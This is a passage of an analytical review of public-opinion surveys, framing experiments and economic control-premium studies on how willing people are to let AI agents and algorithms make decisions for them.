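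The sample instructions vary the task as well as the agent's authority. Returning shoes is a chore, a family holiday is expensive and personal, and groceries are neither. If respondents pictured tasks like these, part of the decline reflects what they imagined the agent doing. The firm's figures do differ by type of purchase, with 12.5% open to fully autonomous purchasing for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, compared with 7.0% for hotels and flights. One participant from Hong Kong told Accenture's interviewers that an agent could buy detergent, rice and even plane tickets, but that they would rather choose the hotel room and airline seat personally.

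Accenture also asked about each stage of shopping, from discovering products to managing returns, and published the answer options. Respondents could say that the agent "handles completely, no need for me to be involved", that it works independently but they validate before it acts, that they would work with it, or that they would handle the step themselves. The firm gave these answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, averaged the points and divided by 3.

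This kind of score cannot show how many people would give up control. Suppose half of a group would let the agent handle payment completely and the other half would not involve it. The average is 1.5 points, which gives a score of 0.5. A second group, in which half would validate the agent's work and half would work alongside it, also scores 0.5, although nobody in it would delegate fully.

The same survey contains another 74% figure, which is easily confused with the one in the table. It is the share of consumers who would trust an AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them. Because this is a comparison, someone who would trust neither with her bank card can still prefer the agent. The figure is compatible with only 9% being willing to let an agent buy alone, and is little evidence of how many people want to delegate their shopping.

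Other surveys find much less interest, even in modest help. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, asked 322 US consumers in January 2026 whether they would let AI narrow their choices. 31% were willing for household supplies and 28% for personal electronics. In Accenture's survey, 86.9% were open to collaborating with an agent on routine purchases such as groceries and household products. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, because a random sample of 322 would usually be within about five points of the true figure. Accenture's sample included countries such as India, Brazil and China, where enthusiasm for AI may be higher than in the United States. Being "open to" working with an agent is also a smaller commitment than letting AI decide which products you see.

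### Reported use of AI that acts alone

According to another consulting firm, many people already delegate more to AI than these answers suggest. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 16% of 18,152 people in 23 markets said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. The uses included buying products through AI agents (10%), letting AI refill shopping carts and make purchases (11%), letting it manage finances and carry out banking tasks (11%), and riding in a self-driving vehicle (9%).

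EY's 16% covers banking and transport as well as shopping, so the gap between it and Accenture's 9% may not mean that more people delegate than say they would. The 10% who reported buying through agents is a closer comparison, and it almost matches Accenture's figure for willingness. The two surveys covered different countries, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as AI and as acting without intervention. A customer whose retailer automatically sends her coffee capsules every month could reasonably report that, even though the order may involve no AI and she may have approved it only once. The share who said they had used a self-driving vehicle rose from 5% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Some may have meant a driverless taxi and others their own car's driver-assistance system.

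The four uses also overlap heavily. Their shares add up to 41%, so the 16% who had used autonomous AI reported between two and three of them on average. They may be a small group of enthusiasts who delegate in many parts of life, though some may be people who tick most of the boxes in any questionnaire.

EY described ten situations and asked people whether they would prefer AI to act autonomously, act as an assistant, or not be involved. The share choosing autonomous AI was 36% for applying discounts at the checkout, 19% for household shopping online and 14% for financial investments. The 19% for household shopping was about twice the share in Accenture's survey who were open to autonomous purchasing of similar goods.

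The description of a task can make it sound more or less serious. EY reports in its text that 21% were open to an AI assistant booking doctor's appointments automatically, but its chart appears to give the same figure under the label "Health decisions based on wearable data". A reader who saw only the label would think that a fifth of people were ready to let AI make medical decisions, when they may have accepted only automatic appointment booking.

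More than a third of people who did not use AI said they would trust autonomous AI to resolve customer service problems, about the same share as the 34% of the whole sample who preferred autonomous AI for this. Non-users cannot have been judging from experience, and may have been thinking of how unpleasant it is to spend an hour on the phone to a billing department. When EY asked what benefits people expected from organisations' use of AI, 57% chose faster service and 57% lower prices, but only 25% wanted to make fewer decisions themselves. Autonomous AI may therefore appeal to people more as a way to save time than as a way to avoid making decisions.

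In the countries EY calls pioneer markets, which include Brazil and South Korea, 24% had used autonomous AI, compared with 11% in lagging markets. But the share of people using autonomous AI was one of three measures EY used to select the pioneers, so part of this difference comes from how it grouped the countries.

The report's subtitle says that "what people do, not what they say" is shaping adoption, but all the report's figures on use come from survey answers. EY and Accenture both sell advice on adopting AI, and in their reports they urge companies to prepare for customers who delegate. This may influence which numbers the firms emphasise, though it does not make the numbers wrong. Accenture opens with the comparison with a best friend, and EY writes that the question is "no longer whether people will accept autonomous AI". Yet in EY's own survey, 84% of respondents had not used any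 autonomous AI in the previous six months, and seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential.

### Replacing politicians with algorithms

Some of the strongest apparent support for handing over decisions comes from surveys about government. IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that a quarter of respondents across eight European countries would have preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country.

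Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked a more concrete question: how respondents would feel if their national parliament had fewer human members and an AI algorithm took the vacated seats, using their personal data "to maximise your interests". Overall, 51% of Europeans were in favour, and support was higher in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%). Most respondents in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

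The 2019 and 2021 surveys used different questions, so their results do not show that support doubled. The first question was about important decisions in general, and the second was about giving AI some of the seats in parliament, which would leave human members in place. The university's own list of key findings nevertheless refers to "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms". Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) has a similar headline, though the article explains that only some seats would go to AI.

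Two features of the 2021 question probably raised support. It described an algorithm that would maximise the voter's interests, so respondents did not have to consider whether it would work. It also offered no neutral answer, so they had to be strongly or somewhat in favour or against. Elsewhere in the same survey, 41% of Europeans chose "I don't know" when asked whether Europe should side with China or the United States. Many people must have been equally undecided about algorithms in parliament.

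The sample of 2,769 people in 11 countries was also small for comparing countries, with about 250 people in each if the researchers divided it evenly. A random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference between Spain and Italy could be due to chance. The European total of 51% is too close to half to establish a majority.

The people who ran the surveys thought that distrust of politicians, and not just enthusiasm for AI, helped explain the answers. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's Center for the Governance of Change in 2019, told TechCentral that the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. His successor, Oscar Jonsson, gave a similar explanation in 2021. The survey offers some support for this view, since Europeans ranked ending corruption first among ways to improve their belief in democracy. People may like the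 idea of an algorithm that can't be bribed without wanting software to make other decisions about them.

The same Europeans were less willing to have AI decide personal matters than to have it make laws. When they had to choose between a human and AI, 30% preferred AI for decisions on their welfare payments and 25% for decisions on their mortgage. The human alternatives were different, and voters who despise their politicians may have no complaint about their bank manager. A single mortgage decision can also determine where a family lives, whereas a member of parliament is one of hundreds.

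These surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most respondents had never talked to a capable AI system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026, but its chapter on public opinion mainly covers sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. These are general attitudes, and people can feel positive about AI without wanting it to govern them.

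More recent American answers give little sign of enthusiasm for AI in politics. In the first wave of the Rutgers monitor, during the 2024 election season, 58% were worried about AI's impact on politics, according to Rutgers University's *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI’s Rising Influence*. In an undated YouGov survey, *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, 13% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the running of local and national government, compared with 43% for healthcare and medicine. Neither survey asked whether people would give AI a seat in Congress, so someone could expect politicians' use of AI to damage politics and still prefer AI to the politicians.

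### What the answer options do

The answer options can change a result as much as the description of the AI. Before asking about mortgages and welfare, IE University told respondents that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans". Respondents then had to choose between a human and AI, and 27% of Americans chose AI for their mortgage. In the Rutgers survey five years later, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final decision on a loan without supervision.

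American opinion may have hardened over those five years, but the answer options alone could account for the gap. Suppose 8% of people want AI to decide on loans by itself, 35% want it to assist a human, and the rest want no AI or are unsure. A pollster who offers all of these options reports 8% for AI. If the only options are a human and AI, people who want both must choose one. If 19 of the 35 percentage points go to AI, the pollster reports 27%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

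The statement about accuracy probably also had an effect, because it gave respondents who believed it a reason to choose AI that the Rutgers researchers did not give theirs. The question could still be a fair way to measure what people would want if AI really were more accurate. But people offered an automated decision by a bank will have their own beliefs about AI, and the question doesn't measure what they want given those beliefs.

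Those beliefs are often mistaken. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what people would get by guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, even though 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. A regular user who says she would let AI handle a task may therefore be more confident than someone who has never used it, but know little more about its weaknesses.

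### Use that surveys cannot observe

Survey respondents can report only the AI use that they remember and recognise as AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Five months later, Rutgers found that 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day. A larger share reported daily use in the later survey than regular use in the earlier one. Use may have grown in between, but respondents may also disagree about what "regularly" means, and a list of familiar products can remind people of tools they had forgotten. Online recruitment may also have raised the Rutgers figures, although the researchers adjusted for internet use.

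People also use AI without noticing it. In EY's survey, 31% said they had used AI to find the best route when driving or travelling. Someone who follows a navigation app to work every morning but thinks of it as a map would have answered no. The app maker's logs would show how often she took the suggested route, and similar records exist for driverless taxis and programming tools.

Even accurate reports of AI use would not show that people wanted to use it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Since 44% used AI for work, up to seven in ten of them may have had no choice. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

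### Being decided about

Many of the survey questions that people answer most cautiously concern decisions that are not theirs to delegate. A job applicant may object to AI because it might treat her unfairly, while the employer saves the cost of reading applications. Her answer is weak evidence of whether she would let AI choose a plumber for her.

Yam and colleagues found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own healthcare for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. In the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people how much say they thought they had in whether healthcare providers used AI in their care. Only 17% answered a great deal or quite a bit, while 34% said not too much and 20% said none.

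People who feel they have no say may ask for rules instead. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 77% wanted schools to do so for students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either requirement. Disclosure would tell a job applicant that AI had assessed her but would not let her refuse the assessment. Respondents who want disclosure may be willing to accept an AI assessment, or may want to know about it so they can contest the result.

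Pollsters could better measure willingness to delegate by asking people about decisions that are theirs to make. They could ask a hiring manager whether she would let AI reject applicants without her approval, and ask an applicant whether she would let an agent accept a job offer for her. A mistake by the manager's AI, unlike one by the applicant's, would mainly hurt other people. An ordinary poll couldn't separate the effect of the respondents' roles from the effect of such differences between the decisions, so some researchers instead give similar people randomly varied descriptions of a decision.

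## Scenario experiments on framing

In a scenario experiment, researchers randomly vary the details of a case that people read, then ask them what they would accept. Half the participants might read that a booking agent asks for approval before it pays, and the other half that it pays without asking. If 60% of the first group would use the agent and 40% of the second, the approval step has raised stated willingness by about 20 percentage points.

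Researchers call such changes in a description "framing", whether they describe a different agent, such as one that asks before it pays, or only rename the same one, such as by calling it "smart software" instead of "an algorithm". It is sensible for a traveller's answer to depend on the approval step, but a traveller whose answer depends on the name may not have had a firm opinion to begin with.

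### How a conjoint design works

A conjoint design varies several features at once, so that researchers can compare their effects. Suppose travellers choose between a human travel agent, whose description never changes, and an AI agent. The AI agent saves them either $20 or $80, and either asks before paying or doesn't. Each traveller sees one of the four versions at random, and these shares choose the AI agent:

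| | Saves $20 | Saves $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before paying | 50% | 80% |
| Pays without asking | 30% | 60% |

The approval step adds 20 percentage points whichever amount the agent saves. The extra $60 adds 30 points with or without approval, which is one point for every $2. Removing the approval step therefore loses the agent as many customers as reducing the savings by $40. The travellers never had to put a dollar value on approval, which most people would find hard to do.

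Whether money or approval looks more important depends on the amounts the researchers picked. Money looked more important with the original amounts. If the researchers had compared savings of $20 and $30, the extra $10 would have added only 5 points, and approval would have looked four times as important as money. The exchange rate is $40 in both cases, so it is a better summary than a ranking.

### Trading control for better results

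Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) used this method in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* to test whether people object to algorithms themselves or to losing control over a decision. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the samples in the three experiments add up to 631.

In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market. They could use a human expert or an algorithm, which a summary table showed side by side. Each had an estimated return of either 3% or 21%. Each either gave advice that the investor could reject, or chose the investments and took the money from the investor's account without any input from them. Participants each saw one of the 16 possible combinations and rated which option they would use, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

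The second experiment gave 210 people £1 each to invest and paid them the result. In the third, 210 people imagined that a human or an algorithm would choose someone for them to date, with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how far each feature moved the average answer towards the algorithm (plus) or the human (minus).

| Feature | Imagined investment | Paid investment | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
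| Algorithm gives better results | +2.40 | +2.04 | +1.30 |
| Human gives better results | −2.13 | −1.85 | −1.21 |
| User controls the algorithm's decision | +0.50 | Not significant | +1.70 |
| User controls the human's decision | −0.67 | Not significant | −1.69 |
| Variation in answers explained by results | 46% | 46% | 18% |
| Variation in answers explained by control | 3% | Under 1% | 28% |

Investors had no clear preference between the human and the algorithm. Their average answer was 3.75 in the imagined case (*d* = −0.11) and 4.09 in the paid one, and both differences from the midpoint of 4 could be due to chance. In dating, people leaned slightly towards the human (3.5, *d* = −0.23), but they clearly preferred an algorithm that left them the final say to a human who did not (5.55). Schaap and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to support the claim that people are generally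 averse to algorithms.

They also describe control as having only a modest impact on investors, but that conclusion depends on the returns they chose to offer. Few people would turn down a 21% return for a 3% one to keep a veto. If preference rises evenly with the return, which an experiment with only two levels can't check, control over the algorithm was worth nearly four percentage points of return, and control over the human nearly six. By the paper's own figures, the world's stock markets return about 10% on average, so giving up four points to keep the final say would cost an investor a large share of the average return.

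The paid experiment is weaker evidence that people stop caring about control when money is at stake. The published figures imply that control still moved answers by up to 0.3 points, and the drop from the first experiment could be due to chance in samples of this size. The stakes were also much lower. Participants invested a pound of the researchers' money instead of imagining that they were investing a tenth of their income, so they had hardly any reason to want a veto.

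Control mattered about three times as much in dating as in the imagined investment, and this comparison is easier to interpret because the researchers varied control in the same way in both. One likely reason for the difference is that most investors want roughly the same thing, a higher return, which an expert can judge for them, while only the person going on the date can say whether she likes the look of the match. A service that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about her, and without a veto she could not turn down the match before the date.

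### What people would hand to an AI agent

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) covered many more decisions. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly selected use from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

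Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their answers and "none" in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, they wanted most automation in travel (2.40) and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Personal finance averaged 2.07, close to the middle, but respondents were more likely than they were overall both to hand over the whole task (17%) and to hand over none of it (19%).

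Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of desired automation, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they would let AI take the lead in a joint team (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the task (0.16), or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted slightly less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other answers.

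These are correlations, because the researchers varied the tasks but only measured trust and the other predictors. Trust may make people want automation, but people who like the idea of automating a chore may also talk themselves into trusting the agent. Past use may likewise be a result of wanting automation, since people probably tried AI first on the tasks they most wanted to be rid of. Wanting AI to take the lead is so similar to wanting it to do more of the work that the correlation between them explains little.

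People's general attitude to AI did not predict how much automation they wanted for a task. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are about that specific behaviour. But part of the reason may be statistical. If people who like AI also trust the agent more, general attitude will explain little in a model that already includes trust.

The sample was also unusually friendly to AI. Everyone had used it, 62% felt positive about it, and 54% used a language model at least daily. They therefore probably wanted more automation than the general population would, though the ranking of tasks may be similar.

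Respondents wanted automation most for travel, but the median respondent would pay only $5 for a single use of an automated travel agent, compared with $15 for help at work, where people wanted less automation. The payments were hypothetical, and answers about a single payment ranged from zero (about 29% of answers) to $200,000.

### Letting AI act while keeping the decision

Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described, in their own words, how the agent should work. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming. Another wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", in which the agent carries out much of the task and the person keeps the consequential decisions.

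Someone scheduling an appointment might want the AI to do the work but leave her the final say. The AI can take over comparing calendars and writing messages, which is most of the tedium, and she can check the proposed time before committing to it, which is where most of the possible harm lies. Approving a proposal takes a few seconds, so she gives up almost none of the convenience. This works less well for live translation, where stopping to approve each sentence would defeat the purpose. In answers about translation, 70% asked the AI to do the work itself, compared with 77% for scheduling appointments. For emotional distress, 92% asked for help or company in working through it.

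It is uncertain how common this wish is. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve or override what the agent did, although the paper's summary presents the wish as frequent. Requests for the AI to assist (66%) or to carry out the task (48%) were far more common, and 26% of the answers included both. An answer such as "help me check things" could come from someone who expects to decide everything herself, or from someone who hasn't thought about it. People who don't mention approval may also take it for granted. Approval made a large difference in the travel surveys that asked about it directly.

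### Moral, subjective and personal decisions

Earlier scenario experiments often seemed to find a much stronger dislike of machines. In Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, people in the United States and Canada rated how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make decisions about life, death and liberty. Each person rated only one of the two. Participants rated machines far less acceptable than humans for life-and-death decisions on the road (*d* = −1.60) and for parole (*d* = −1.61). The gap was smaller, but still clear, when a machine decided to operate on a child and the operation succeeded (*d* = −0.62).

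Bad outcomes do not explain the gap in acceptance between human and computer decision-makers. One experiment described a drone strike that either killed a terrorist or missed him and killed four children. Success made people more accepting of the decision-maker by about the same amount whether it was an officer or a computer.

Bigman and Gray suggest that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both reason and feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the machine found it less acceptable, but that is again a correlation. When the researchers gave the machine an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with somewhat more feeling but did not accept it more. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose instead that people expect algorithms to look only at outcomes, and object to this when a choice involves a moral trade-off. In *People expect artificial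 moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report a similar expectation from four studies with 2,604 people, who also distrusted advisers that reasoned this way. If this explanation is right, a machine that kept promises and respected rights should meet less resistance, even if nobody thought it could feel.

Later tests have repeated the main finding without settling how much it matters. In a dilemma about a runaway trolley, participants in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* seemed to care more about whether a human or an AI decided than about the choice itself. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, people still preferred a human driver, but the moral principle behind the choice mattered more to them than who was driving. The preference for humans may not extend to advice. In the pilot for *Advice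 quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, about 60% preferred the AI's ethical advice to a human expert's.

Around the same time, other researchers argued that acceptance depends on whether a task seems objective. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports click rates for advertisements offering advice from a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Clicking did not commit anyone to taking the advice, but these people didn't know that anyone was studying their opinions.

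Schaap and colleagues also found a preference for the human in their dating experiment, but a much weaker one. A likely reason is that their participants knew how accurate each matchmaker was and whether they could refuse the match. People who saw the advertisements had to guess these things, and many may have assumed that an algorithm would be bad at matchmaking.

Medical decisions are personal and have high stakes. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will ignore what is unique about them. Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer AI when it outperforms the human, and that researchers too often present the aversion as if no advantage could outweigh it. Both claims can be right, since a patient may see neglect of her particular case as a serious drawback and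 still choose the system that is more often correct. But a high success rate among other patients will not reassure her much if she believes her case is unusual.

### What a framing changes

The experiments change five parts of a description, and most of these changes give people new facts to consider.

| What changes | Example | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| The label | The same advice comes from a person or an algorithm | Who produced it, but not how good it is |
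| The human alternative | The human official may have favourites | How good the other option is |
| The stated accuracy | The machine succeeds in 95% of cases | How good the machine is, if they believe it |
| The power to override | A person can reject the decision | How much control they or others keep |
| The stakes | A mistake spoils an evening or costs a life | What an error would cost |

Labelling a judgement as human or algorithmic does not by itself shift people's preferences in a consistent direction. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic judgement across a range of estimates and forecasts. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, varied what participants knew about who had answered a set of economic questions, and found no systematic preference for the human's answers. Companies sometimes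 act as if the human label were safer. The clothing service Stitch Fix combines algorithms with human judgement but, as Logg and colleagues note, includes a personal note from a stylist with each delivery.

The description of the human alternative gets less attention. In Bigman and Gray's parole experiment, the alternative was a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and the description stressed the emotional testimony of victims. Participants might have favoured the machine more if the alternative had been one overworked official. *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* describes two experiments that prompted people to think a human decision-maker might be partial, to test whether they would then prefer AI. Schaap and colleagues argue that earlier studies often favoured the human by giving less information about the algorithm. If so, part of the apparent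 aversion to algorithms was a reasonable guess by people who had been told little about them.

Stated accuracy can have a very large effect or no significant effect. When Bigman and Gray described a doctor and a machine that both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine to decide about the operation, compared with 72% when the machine succeeded 95% of the time. Other participants read about only one decision-maker, were told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and rated how acceptable the decision-maker was. Their ratings were not significantly higher for a machine with a 95% success rate than for one with 75%.

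The researchers attribute the difference to seeing the two side by side. But the groups also answered different questions: one chose a decision-maker, while the other judged whether it was appropriate for a particular decision-maker to decide. Someone can choose the more accurate machine for a child's sake and still think hospitals shouldn't let machines make such decisions. The result is also relevant to the investment experiments, where a summary table showed 3% next to 21%. Most people who encounter an AI agent see one product on its own, so differences in performance may influence them less than they influenced those participants.

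The power to override can belong to different people. In another version of the operation, 64 of 100 participants wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the machine's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the machine to decide alone. The option most participants chose gives the doctor, not the patient's family, the final say. In the experiments by Schaap and colleagues, the user herself could refuse. Pollsters who ask about "human oversight" usually mean control by a professional, which is a poor substitute for personal control if people distrust the professional.

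People may also want to keep more of a decision for themselves when their adviser is an AI rather than a human. According to the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov found that, in health and finance, participants wanted a human expert to set out the options and recommend one, but wanted an AI only to set out the options.

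Castelo and colleagues found that people rely less on algorithms when the consequences are more serious. A scenario can only describe those consequences, however, so participants have no more to lose when they read about surgery than when they read about films. Hüholt and Szech had to pay out real donations to create stakes that participants could affect.

### When only the words change

Some framings only repeat what people already believe. In their first drone experiment, Bigman and Gray described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the officer as having a great capacity for it. When they repeated the experiment without either phrase, the gap was *d* = −1.03 instead of −1.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants thought the computer had almost no capacity for feeling, rating it 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1.

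Other rewordings had a clear effect. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* compared two Facebook ads for the same algorithmic dating advice. The ad that added that studies show objective data to be the best way to choose a partner drew more clicks than the one that only mentioned the advice. Castelo and colleagues also asked people to rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 when people read that prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. The gap almost disappeared among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

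Participants may have been responding to the wording or to the information it gave them. The algorithm and the task stayed the same, which suggests the wording. But each description also made a claim about what the task requires, and anyone who believed that claim had a reason to change their mind. The distinction depends on whether the claim was true and whether participants could already have known it. A false description may change as many minds as a true one, but it doesn't help people judge the algorithm.

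The two kinds of framing need different handling. If an added fact changes people's answers, as the statement about AI's accuracy may have done in IE University's survey, pollsters should report the result as what people would accept if the fact were true. If a synonym changes the answers, neither version is reliable, but reporting both would at least show how easily opinion shifts.

### The agent people imagine and the agent they meet

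A common objection to all of these experiments is that participants never use the agent. A description can state that an investment algorithm returns 21%, but a real customer would wonder whether to believe the company's claim. A description also leaves out the half-hour spent connecting a bank account and mistakes such as booking the wrong airport. Wheeler and colleagues accept that preferences may change once users experience real errors, benefits and costs.

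Experience with chatbots may not help people imagine an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study in which students used a working general-purpose agent, OpenClaw. The students had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of software that can send emails, write files and run commands by itself. The researchers wanted to learn whether users' complaints come from mistakes in the agent's work or from actions beyond what they thought they had authorised. Scenarios rarely cover the second kind of complaint, because participants know from the description exactly what the agent will do.

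The paid investment experiment answers only part of the objection. People still preferred higher returns when they received the money, but they were again choosing between written descriptions. No algorithm traded for them, and everyone who went ahead received the full 21%, so participants had no chance to see the agent perform worse than promised.

Schaap and colleagues cite research suggesting that scenario and conjoint experiments can reproduce real choices. This is most plausible when people also make the real choice from a list of features, as on a fare-comparison website, and less plausible for an agent that people come to know through months of use. They also cite Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), who found that a stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

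The objection weakens estimates of how many people would delegate more than it weakens comparisons between descriptions. An estimate that 15% of people would hand over an entire task depends on the agent they imagined, and a better or worse agent could change it a lot. Comparisons should hold up better because people in both groups are likely to overlook the same setup effort and the same errors. In the research on hypothetical bias, steak shoppers similarly overstated their purchases but not the relative value of a better cut.

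## Experiments in which keeping control costs money

Economists can measure in money how much people want to decide for themselves. They offer a person a delegate who would probably earn her more than she would earn alone, and see how much better the delegate has to be before she hands over the decision. The expected gain she gives up to decide for herself is her control premium.

On average, people in these experiments pay to keep control, but usually not much. This suggests that survey answers in favour of control reflect at least some real preference. A sizeable minority pay to avoid choosing.

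### Betting on oneself or on a partner

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to the 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues, students at the University of Delaware looked at ten logic puzzles from their own quiz and ten from their partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that they or the partner would solve each one. They learned that they would be betting only after giving these estimates. Each bet set one of their own questions against one of the partner's and paid $20 if the person they had backed answered correctly. The screen showed only the two probabilities they had given, not the questions. Everyone took the quiz afterwards, whichever way they had bet.

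Suppose a student thinks she has a 50% chance of solving her question and her partner has a 55% chance of solving his. A bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10, and a bet on him is worth 0.55 × $20 = $11. If she backs herself, she gives up $1 on average, so control is worth at least that much to her. Her choices in further bets narrow down the amount.

| Her chance | Partner's chance | Cost of backing herself | Her bet |
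|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | None | Herself |
| 50% | 50% | None | Herself |
| 50% | 55% | $1 | Herself |
| 50% | 65% | $3 | Partner |

If a student will pay $1 to keep control but not $3, the researchers would put her premium at $2, halfway between. In the experiment, the choices of 69 out of 84 students fitted a fixed limit of this kind.

According to the published paper, participants backed themselves in 64.9% of decisions, but would have done so in 56.4% if they had wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, given what they believed. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

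### Overconfidence or a taste for control

A student who backs herself may want control, or she may simply overestimate her skill at puzzles. Asking for her estimates first helps separate the two. Each question was equally likely to appear on either side of a bet, so students who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money would have backed themselves half the time. Overconfidence raised that to 56.4%. Students actually backed themselves 64.9% of the time, and the researchers attribute the remaining 8.5 percentage points, which the estimates don't explain, to a taste for control.

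The same split applies to a single bet. Suppose the student who put her chances at 50% really has a 40% chance, while she is right about her partner's 55%. Backing herself costs her 0.15 × $20 = $3 on average, but she knows about only $1 of it. The other $2 comes from overconfidence. A researcher would need her estimates, as well as her bet and quiz results, to divide the $3 this way.

This depends on honest estimates, so the researchers paid some participants for theirs. The computer picked a question and drew a random percentage. If the student's estimate was higher than the draw, she won $20 for a correct answer. Otherwise she got a lottery that paid $20 with the probability drawn. If she believes her chance is 50% but claims 70%, a draw of 60% leaves her with what she sees as a 50% chance of winning instead of a 60% one. But a student who would rather depend on herself than on a lottery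 still has a reason to exaggerate. Her inflated estimate then makes betting on herself look financially worthwhile, which hides part of the premium she pays for control. Partly for this reason, Owens and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

The size of the effect also depends on whether people can see the probabilities when they bet. In the draft, students who had stated probabilities backed themselves in 59.9% of bets, only 3.6 points more than their estimates implied. The 64.9% came from a separate group of 22 students, who saw the questions but gave no estimates. The researchers think that the first group found it harder to favour themselves with the odds on the screen. That is plausible, but nobody measured what the 22 believed, and they may have backed themselves more often partly because they were more confident of being right.

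Students also differed widely in how much they would pay to keep control. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 a bet, depending on how the researchers treated students who had never knowingly given up money. On the stricter count, 45 of the 69 students had no premium, 18 would pay $3.02 on average, and 6 would pay to depend on their partner. Many of those who paid nothing still preferred control when it was free. Of the 26 who faced a bet with equal odds, 19 backed themselves every time.

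Students were less willing to keep control when it cost them more. When the two probabilities were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always chose the bet they thought more likely to pay. If people treat software the same way, the wish for control will matter most where an algorithm is only slightly better than its user.

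Dislike of the unknown could explain part of the premium, since people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. The researchers tested this by telling some students their partner's score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had solved the question. The average student's premium did not fall. But when the researchers pooled all the bets, the effect among these students almost vanished, which they attributed to a few people who repeatedly paid to back their partner. The group had 26 students, too few for the test to be conclusive.

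### Paying for control with open eyes

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured the premium people place on control without asking them how good they thought they were. A participant acting as a boss could choose a project herself or leave the choice to a subordinate. The researchers found the point at which she found the two options equally attractive. They also asked her to value the gamble each option gave her, presented as a plain lottery with nobody in charge. If she valued the gamble that came with control at $10 and the one that came with delegation at $12, control itself was worth $2 to her, because she had treated the two options as equal.

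Korting's *Taking a Load Off* (2019) reports an average premium of 16.7% in that experiment. The premium depended on how much was at stake, and it shrank when the interests of the boss and the subordinate conflicted. Korting suggests that fairness is part of the reason, because a boss who kept control in that case might have to impose a worse result on the subordinate.

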